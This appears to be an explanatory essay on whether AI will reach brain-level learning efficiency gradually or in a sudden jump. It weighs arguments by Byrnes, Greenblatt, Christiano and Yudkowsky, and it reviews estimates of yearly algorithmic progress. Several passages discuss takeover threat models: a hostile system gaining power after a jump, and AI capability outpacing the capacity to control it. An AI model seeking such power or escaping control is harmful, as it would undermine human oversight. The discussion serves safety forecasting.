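# Gradual algorithmic progress towards brain-level efficiency in AI, and the case for a sudden jump

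## What brain-level efficiency means and why the route to it matters

Brain-level efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) means reaching adult human competence with about as much computation as a person's brain performs between birth and adulthood. It can also mean doing so with about as much data as a person takes in over those years. No AI system has yet done this across the general range of human skills. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and may also use far more computation.

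The brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, so the dispute is mainly about how AI will reach it. Some researchers expect a long series of improvements to close the gap, each small relative to the whole. Others expect a single discovery to close most of it within months. Much of the planning for AI safety assumes gradual progress.

### How developers train, run and compare models

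These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. To train a network, developers feed it examples and let an algorithm adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. One form of it, reasoning training, teaches a language model to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Another technique, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying an ability this way takes relatively little computing, but somebody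 must have built the stronger model first. Running the finished model is called inference.

Both activities consume compute, the amount of calculation involved, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a whole job is given in FLOP, while speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. The work runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

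AI models generally perform better with more training compute, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit curves to it. These curves, called scaling laws, relate a model's performance to its training compute, its size and the quantity of its data. According to Bengio and colleagues, multiplying training compute by ten tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and the pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. This is an observed regularity, and it could fail at scales that nobody has tried.

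Scaling laws also give us a way to measure how much better a new method is. If a developer needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a new method reaches the same score with 50, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 2. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, uses this measure with the model's prediction error as the score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had earlier applied the same idea to techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They asked how much extra training compute would have produced an equal improvement. The measure is useful because it puts very different inventions on one scale. Two gains of 2 multiply to a gain of 4 if they don't interfere with each other.

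A developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains this through "effective compute", which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If efficiency doubles, 100 units of compute can train a model that would have needed 200 units before.

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from better algorithms and from better data, for instance when developers filter out poor web pages. Algorithmic progress is only the part that comes from better algorithms. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but gains from cleaner data are not evidence of steady algorithmic progress.

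Some innovations are also scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Such a method may provide little gain in a small experiment but a large gain in a frontier training run, so anyone who quotes its gain has to state the scale.

### Efficiency in compute and efficiency in data

Comparing AI with the brain requires an estimate of how much the brain computes. The usual starting point is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), which estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals passing between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second. Modelling the effect of one signal takes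 perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

To turn that speed into a quantity of learning, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied it by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time an infant takes to reach peak productivity (TAI stands for transformative AI):

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The estimate is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's main method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith left up to a 10% chance that the true requirement exceeds 10^21 FLOP/s. Even so, 10^24 FLOP has become a standard figure for human learning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) compares it with a hypothetical future training run of 10^29 FLOP. If each operation in that run were as useful as one in the brain, the model would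 have learned 100,000 times less efficiently than a person.

The comparison is less clear-cut for existing models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to a comparison in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That is 20 human lifetimes of compute. GPT-4 fell short of a capable adult in many respects, so the real efficiency gap was wider, but a factor of 20 alone is well within the error of the brain estimate.

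Matching the brain could take less than 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might need fewer. Forethought similarly argues that learning could be more efficient than it is in humans, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological limits.

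The second sense of brain-level efficiency is sample efficiency, or how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. The human advantage is easier to see here, because counting data requires no theory of what neurons compute. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Cotra calculates that, at human reading speed, this amounts to about 100 lifetimes of experience. The count leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches, as well as what evolution has already built in. Babies may start with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language, while a network that starts from random weights has to learn all of that from its data.

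A system can be efficient with compute but not with data, or the reverse. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP of training compute by Cotra's account, a tenth of the human lifetime figure. Yet it went through 10,000 lifetimes of play to master that one game. A learner with little data can use more compute on each example by going over it again or thinking about it for longer. A discovery that transformed sample efficiency might therefore save much less compute than the reduction in data suggests.

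### The two positions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects algorithms to improve gradually, taking a good while to go from far less efficient than the brain to equally efficient. Developers would add improvements to their mainstream models as they found them. Even a radically different learning method would change this less than one might expect, because a weaker, less efficient version would come first. That version would need a lot of hardware, and developers could combine it with existing language models. Progress might speed up, perhaps sharply. Greenblatt thinks a sudden leap from little understanding of the brain's methods to a complete working system is possible but unlikely.

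Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a sudden jump instead. Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms with AI safety in mind, thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core which language models lack and which somebody will eventually find. Training a human-level system from scratch might then take something like one consumer gaming GPU. He expects the new method to go from looking irrelevant to far surpassing people in at most two years, and possibly in almost no time. If an efficiency gain worth many years of the earlier trend arrives within months, it is a jump. Installed hardware would also far exceed what the new algorithm needs (a compute overhang), so the hardware's owners could scale the algorithm up at once.

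The word "continuous" causes confusion in this debate. In AI forecasting it usually means that progress follows the trend extrapolated from past data, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing AI safety group, points out in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Progress can be continuous in this sense without being slow. Google DeepMind's safety plan likewise assumes that progress is roughly smooth relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. This leaves open how fast progress is in calendar time, since capabilities can surge if the inputs do.

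### Why a gradual route seems safer, and how far that goes

The most common reason for preferring a gradual route is that people can learn from each system before the next one arrives. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if progress is discontinuous, developers can only rehearse for a single decisive moment, so they have to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI took that approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The document says that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to study the present one in use. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) described a slower transition as easier to make safe, since it leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment and for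 society to adapt.

This reasoning assumes that the systems people study resemble the ones that will later be dangerous, which Byrnes denies. If the new kind of AI goes from obscurity to superhuman ability in a few months of laboratory work, its developers may never deploy a weaker version, and experience with language models may carry over poorly. That whole change might even happen in a single training run. Safety researchers would then have to prepare their tests and methods while the approach still seemed good for little more than toy demonstrations.

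Regulation is also easier on the gradual route, at least while the best systems need enormous data centres, which governments can find and few companies can afford. Byrnes estimates that after a jump, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superhuman system from scratch. Knowing where the large data centres are would then help regulators only a little.

The route also affects the balance of power, for which the size of the steps matters more than their number. When progress comes in modest steps that rivals can copy, they soon catch up with a laboratory that makes a discovery, and no single actor gets far ahead. Less capable AI systems would also be at work throughout the economy by the time a stronger one appeared. They could already have fixed insecure computers and taken the profitable opportunities that a hostile system might otherwise use to gain power. Byrnes doubts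 that this would hold against a large jump, because whoever reached the much stronger system first could overwhelm everything that came before it.

Easy copying also creates risks, however. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency improves quickly and others can reproduce the improvements, then soon after frontier models can help novices develop biological weapons, those novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. Efficiency gains also make it harder for regulators to identify dangerous models by their training compute. Even without a sudden jump, a threshold that catches a certain ability this year will miss it a few years later.

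Steady exponential progress can also be very fast. Bengio and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, efficiency rises 729-fold in six years, so an institution that takes six years to write and enforce a rule would face models several hundred times cheaper to train than those it had in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

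What models can do can also change suddenly while efficiency improves smoothly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, which models became sharply better at once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. A dangerous skill could appear in the same way while every measure of average performance stayed on trend.

What matters for safety is therefore how fast AI advances relative to the means of controlling it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between them as

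G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI stands for the capability of AI systems and C_control for the capability to control them, both on a common scale. Whenever the first grows faster than the second, G widens, however smooth the two curves are. A widening gap does not by itself mean that control has failed, since the gap may have started small or safeguards may have had room to spare. But slow progress in AI combined with still slower progress in safeguards would widen it just as surely as a jump, only with more time for somebody to notice.

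## Theoretical arguments for a gradual approach and for a jump

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in AI well before language models existed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected smooth progress spread over many separate specialities, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then took up the gradualist side. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Greenblatt's position descends from Christiano's, and Byrnes's is much closer to Yudkowsky's.

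### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano starts from the premises that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If many people want the technology, somebody should therefore build the worse version first and profit from it. That version should have had its own slightly worse predecessor, and so on back to today's systems. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano judges that this reasoning has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

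From this he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Applying the argument to efficiency requires a further assumption, that developers can make up for an inefficient method with more hardware. A method that needs a thousand human lifetimes of compute to reach adult competence is a worse version of one that needs a single lifetime. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, the worse version would take 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, and a company with enough accelerators could train it. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano suggested measuring progress by how fast the compute needed for a task falls, since almost any task can at first be done only with a lot of compute and later with less. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

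Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors but denies that the precursors have proportionate effects. A system with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later system need not have 95% of that system's ability. He points out that there was no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is humans. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so he argues that a small change to a brain must be able to greatly widen the range of things it can do. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific or technological ability, and that traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers, he argues, do optimise for usefulness, so if generality is very useful, they will accept higher costs or slower speeds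 to get an early, clumsy form of it. Yudkowsky thinks this reply explains away the one relevant case without giving any positive reason to expect smooth progress.

Christiano's reply seems stronger for efficiency than for generality. Compute is one of an AI company's largest expenses, and its engineers constantly work to use it more efficiently. But they work on the methods the company already uses. Nobody is putting comparable effort into making an obscure alternative useful, so the alternative could improve abruptly for the same reason that primate brains did.

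The two men discussed a related case, AI systems that work only after somebody adds a particular trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects. He did not expect it of the best systems, because the people who build those have already made the easy improvements. He also accepted that a new method can produce a giant gain if it improves faster than the established one. Whether it does depends on whether people adopt it while it is still slightly worse than the established method or only once it is far ahead, and he thought early adoption was more likely.

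In another conversation in November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from unusually little experience. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view of frontier AI. But EfficientZero improved sample efficiency, which may save little compute, so it is weaker evidence in this dispute.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

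Byrnes begins his argument in *Foom & Doom 1* with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, Byrnes reasons, somebody could program it and get a machine that sees, talks and invents new sciences. But the existing simulations are toy models with no practical use. He concludes that at least one algorithm capable of human-level intelligence exists and that nobody has yet worked out what it is.

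He then argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design, unmodified, produced farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes attributes this to a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language model developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering labour.

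The cortex shows that a very efficient learner is possible, but it is less certain that it works on principles AI researchers haven't discovered. In the discussion under the essay, one critic observed that several network designs now match the transformer, the design behind most language models, and that none does much better. That would make sense if large networks trained on a great deal of data were already the simple core. Another reader answered that all these designs might share a limitation. A third suspected that language models lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex, in which case developers could add the missing parts to existing models one at a time. Byrnes thinks that AI researchers already know about those parts and use them where they help.

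Once the new method does anything that looks impressive and general, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, as assuming millions of person-years for the same stage.

His estimate is so low partly because of where he places the starting point. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to build its own understanding, as children do when they grow up without hearing a grammatical language and invent one among themselves. Such a system has to learn language, and then do intellectual work that language models can't do, before anyone outside a small research community will care about it. Every obstacle to superintelligence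 that he can think of would have stopped the system before that point. A system that gets past them can gain from more neurons, higher speed and copies that share what they have learned. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, for which reaching the level of a skilled human was the hard part.

Better language models therefore delay the point at which people notice the new method. Language models were much weaker in June 2025, when Byrnes published the essay, than they are now. A method that would have attracted attention then for doing something new might go unnoticed today, and could be much more advanced by the time it stood out.

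Byrnes also challenges those who expect a slow transition to name the ingredient that would slow it. It would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Gradualists can argue that developers would have used any easy improvement, such as running more copies, earlier to make up for some other weakness. But they can't argue this about every ingredient, because something has to be scarce, and Byrnes can't think what that would be. He adds that if researchers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain in minute detail.

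Unlike Yudkowsky's, his argument does not depend on AI improving itself. He thinks that by the time the new system is good at AI research, the same general competence will have made it good at everything else, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

The obvious historical objection is that language models seem to have become more efficient through a long series of improvements. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes calls this account somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he writes, it reflects language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. He refers to his *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which describes two schools of thought. According to one, researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a machine-learning method allows with the data and hardware they have. According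 to the other, there are a great many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans to the first school and reads the history of language models as mild support for it, though he grants that such analogies aren't strong evidence either way. He expects refinement to go even faster after a change of method, because experiments with a system that needs little compute are quick and cheap to repeat.

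### Greenblatt's reply

In a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt accepted the challenge to name a rate-limiter and chose efficiency. The new method might first match top human experts with 1,000 times more compute than a person uses in a lifetime, while already being better than people at a number of specific tasks. Reaching human efficiency would then take a good deal of algorithmic work. In the meantime, developers would be limited by how fast they could add accelerators, and perhaps by how fast the industry could manufacture them. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

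Greenblatt thinks a simple core would not make the work quick. The core of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet the field still needed many years of research to get this far. The brain also looks considerably more complicated than a language model. He is right that the length of a description is a poor guide to how long people need to find it. Byrnes agrees, however, that finding the core is hard. He denies that much remains to be found once a version of it works impressively.

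The two also disagree about whether developers could combine the new method with language models. Greenblatt sees no reason why a brain-like learner couldn't also imitate people much more than humans do. With 10^26 FLOP of imitation on the best data, it would probably perform better, and it would become useful while its own learning was still weak. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. A reflex to repeat his words in similar situations would make it harder for her to understand them. Greenblatt replies that the brain's algorithm needn't be able to use imitation data directly, as long as engineers find some way to benefit from it.

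The gradual side has the better argument on this last point, because developers have a strong commercial reason to look for such combinations and need only one that works. Byrnes's own analogy also supports the gradual side. He compares language models to earlier Go programs, which played quite well before AlphaGo overtook them with a different method. Greenblatt notes that if the parallel holds, language models will first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new method will then overtake them over a year or two with vast computing resources. This differs considerably from a scenario in which a small team makes the jump with a few chips.

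Greenblatt thought that people in AI safety somewhat underrated the possibility of a jump. In the same discussion, in June 2025, he gave about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a leading Nvidia accelerator) would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He also considered a less extreme jump, a gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times more effective compute. He put the chance of this at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any time before AI is far beyond human ability.

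He also treated the growth of investment as evidence. Christiano's view predicted huge spending on AI before it became transformative, whereas Yudkowsky's predicted almost nothing about that period. Greenblatt thought the spending should shift the odds towards gradual progress by a factor of about two, which would barely change the mind of someone who started out confident in a jump.

### Did evolution leave a path of useful steps?

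Another participant in the discussion argued for gradual progress based on how the brain evolved. Evolution searches locally, keeping small changes to an existing animal that help it survive and reproduce. It can't assemble twenty components that are useless until they are all in place. The brain's method must therefore consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, unless the method is so simple that evolution found it in about one step. If there were many innovations, engineers who have discovered some of them should already have something that works. They might have a human-level system that is extremely expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and finding the remaining innovations would take a lot more work.

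This answers Byrnes's appeal to the small genome. A small genome can still encode twenty separate ideas that are each hard to discover, and the six layers of the cortex alone could contain six of them.

One of two good replies, from the person who proposed the argument, is that the steps need not have been equally useful. Every step could have helped at least a little while one produced most of the total value. Evolution would still have kept them all, because local search only requires each step to bring some benefit, however large or small.

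The other reply is that engineers may not follow the route that evolution took. Inventors developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder machines that all worked. But somebody who copies a finished engine piece by piece, in no particular order, may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, because a part that began as an optional improvement can become indispensable once later parts rely on it. Researchers who study the adult human brain are also working from a finished design. They can check their understanding of a part, for example against recordings from nerve cells, even if their copy doesn't do anything useful yet.

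The same commenter suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. Evolution may have taken a long time to get from rats to humans because a larger brain needs more blood vessels and better protection against cancer. An engineer who had reproduced the rat's algorithm would only have to change a number and buy more GPUs to scale it up.

Byrnes replied that the argument does not address his claim. He agrees that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he expects all of that to happen while the system is still worse than a language model, so that nobody outside the project takes much notice.

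The local-search argument makes it unlikely that the brain's algorithm was useless in every form until it was complete. But it is only weak evidence about the size of the steps as an AI developer would measure them. A change that made an animal slightly better at foraging might correspond to a tiny gain in learning efficiency or a tenfold one.

### Twenty innovations

A simple model shows how much depends on the way the parts combine. Suppose that AI is about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and that twenty innovations make up the difference. If they contribute equally and independently, each needs a compute-equivalent gain of the square root of 2, or about 1.41:

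1.41^20 ≈ 1,000 (with the exact square root, 2^10 = 1,024)

If researchers find two such innovations a year, efficiency doubles every year and the gap closes in ten years, with the twentieth innovation improving efficiency by no larger a factor than the first.

If the total stays at 1,024 but one innovation provides a gain of 100, the other nineteen need a combined gain of only about 10, or 1.13 each. At two a year, these small innovations raise efficiency by about 28% annually, so the large one equals nearly nineteen years of progress at that rate, whenever it arrives. In the table below, it arrives tenth.

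In the third case, each part is useless without the others, so the first nineteen discoveries produce no gain and the twentieth produces the full factor of 1,024.

| Innovations found | Twenty equal, independent gains | One gain of 100, found tenth | All twenty needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 300 | 1 |
| 15 | 181 | 555 | 1 |
| 19 | 724 | 906 | 1 |
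| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The real situation is probably between these cases. If fifteen of the equal innovations work alone and the last five work only as a set, completing the set gives a 5.7-fold gain, equal to two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. That would be remarkable in the industry, but it would not close most of the gap. A jump of more than 100-fold from interlocking innovations would require at least fourteen of the twenty to depend on one another. If a single innovation met Greenblatt's threshold of 400-fold, the other nineteen would contribute only about 5% each.

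So a jump across most of the gap requires either a very unequal distribution of gains or unusually interdependent parts. Both are possible, and the arguments from evolution don't rule out either. In this model, Greenblatt and Byrnes can also agree on almost everything about the brain and still disagree about whether there will be a jump. For example, twenty innovations might all fit into a short description, which would make the core simple in Byrnes's sense. But if they worked independently and each took half a year to find, progress would still be gradual.

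The model leaves out the fact that discoveries don't come in random order. A gain of 100 should be easy to detect in experiments, so researchers would probably find it early if they were looking in the right place. With interlocking parts, the first nineteen show no benefit, so a laboratory that judges ideas by their effect on performance would discard each of them. The all-or-nothing case therefore gives the largest jump but is also the hardest to reach, unless researchers have another way to tell that they are on the right track, which Byrnes thinks neuroscience provides.

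### How steady gains can look sudden

Even twenty equal and independent gains could surprise observers, because people usually notice what a system can do more than how efficiently it learned. Suppose a laboratory's training budget is enough for some valuable skill only once efficiency has risen 500-fold. If efficiency doubles every year, it will have risen 256-fold after eight years, and the skill will still be out of reach. After nine years it will have risen 512-fold and the model will have the skill, even though efficiency improved by the same factor in the ninth year as in every other year.

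Long tasks have a similar effect. If a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. At 99% it succeeds in about 37 of 100 attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90. The commercial value may change even more abruptly, because an employer has to pay somebody to check the work until the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked.

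In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky uses a nuclear chain reaction to argue against Christiano's assumption that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come well before AI which is excellent at it. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, 1,000 neutrons will have practically died out after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there will be about 22 million. The factor, which the reactor's engineers control, differs by a fifth of a percent between the two cases.

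These examples show that a surprising new ability is weak evidence of a jump in efficiency. Steady progress can also carry a model across a threshold, but then the model is only just good enough, it still needs the largest available training run, and the next doubling is a year away. After a 1,000-fold jump in efficiency, the same data centre could immediately train a system with 1,000 times more effective compute.

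The relevant threshold could also be the level of existing AI, and here smooth progress can produce a real jump. Suppose that a new method starts out 1,000 times less efficient than language models and steadily doubles its efficiency every month, while language models improve threefold a year. The new method is inferior for more than eleven months, and doesn't affect the frontier of AI until it catches up. Six months after that, it has improved by a further factor of 64, which would have taken language models nearly four years.

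Christiano and Byrnes's underlying disagreement is about whether large companies will notice such a method and invest in it while it is still behind. If they do, they will combine it with their own models and the change at the frontier will be smoother than if they ignore it until it outperforms those models, in which case the change will be sharp. Christiano expects competition to make companies notice such methods early. Byrnes expects the method to resemble many other small research topics until very late, and thinks its developers will need little outside money.

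### Why nobody has found the method yet, and who might

Companies spend so much on AI that somebody should have found a far better way of learning by now, if one exists. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go unnoticed for years after they become possible, though he mentions a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also uses the Riemann hypothesis as an analogy. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859, carried a million-dollar prize, and was still unsolved when he wrote. He argues that its difficulty didn't mean the proof had to be intricate, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover.

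A famous problem with a large reward attached can therefore stay unsolved for generations, and a good learning algorithm might stay undiscovered for that long too. The comparison is weaker on funding, because companies had spent billions of dollars on AI over the previous decade and nobody had spent anything like that on the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes answers only that the spending on AI might not have been enough.

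He cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, as a case where the discovery did turn out to be simple. Researchers were confused about it for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a short and elegant framework. Simple ideas can take a long time to find, but that is no reason to think intelligence rests on one.

Byrnes expects people to make the discovery. He wrote that language models would probably help, but only as research tools like Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. That comparison fails if models can design and run experiments themselves, which Google and PyTorch can't do. Experiments on learning algorithms produce measurable results, which models could use to sort good ideas from bad ones. The discovery would still take time, because a result at small scale may not hold at large scale.

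Byrnes's argument doesn't depend much on this prediction. He wrote that even if language models discovered the method by themselves, he wasn't sure he would care, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. The size of the jump doesn't depend on who finds the method, but the circumstances do. He expects superintelligence to appear in a world not very different from that of 2025, whereas models capable of such a discovery would already be doing research in many other fields.

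It is less clear whether automating AI research would make a jump more likely. Greenblatt lists it among the factors that make a large, sudden gain more plausible, since a wider search will turn up rare ideas sooner. AI systems doing the research could also get through the 1,000-fold improvement that he named as the rate-limiter much faster than people could. But they would also be improving language models while they searched, and each of those improvements would leave a smaller gap for a new method to close.

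## Statistical estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Past efficiency gains give some idea of what to expect next. If gains of several-fold a year have been normal, a threefold improvement would fit the trend, while a 1,000-fold improvement would be unprecedented. Researchers estimate the yearly gain in two main ways. Some fit an equation to many models, with terms for the resources each model used and a term for its date. Others choose a score and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time.

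Recent central estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold. They differ partly because the studies measure different things. Efficiency improves at different rates for training a model with a new ability, reproducing an ability that another model already has, and running a finished model.

### Training efficiency

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how little compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). That is about 1.7-fold a year. The method is easy to understand, but it covers only one task and only networks that researchers can re-run.

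Ho and colleagues used the other approach for language models. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on passages from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They began with a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. To bring in progress over time, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

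N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

In this equation, a newer model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it actually was. Fitting the equation gives the growth rates of effective size and effective data, α′ and β′. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the two. For example, if effective size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, compute efficiency would double every 8.4 months.

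Their preferred version of the equation gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.4), which people often round to threefold. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used a similar equation for about a hundred image models and estimated a doubling time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

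Far fewer studies measure sample efficiency. Ho and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Florian Dorner of systems that learn Atari games and simulated physical tasks by trial and error. The experience that the best systems needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. Sample efficiency in this area therefore improved at about the same pace as compute efficiency did elsewhere, though this doesn't show that one causes the other.

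The 2024 language study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. Extending it is difficult because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, wear out. Within a year or two the best models all score near the top, and the test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one common scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability C to training compute F:

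C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute provides, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of

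e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, because the less capability extra compute provides, the more of the improvement must come from better software. Taken alone, the first two Llama families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

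### Catching up with an existing model

The highest figures come from studies of catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an achievement falls after it is first reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, estimated this rate for models released between 2023 and 2025. It used training compute data from Epoch AI and scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, it fitted a line through only the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median fall in compute across levels was 16-fold a year, while an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold. The paper's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

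Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given score would fall about 40-fold in a year.

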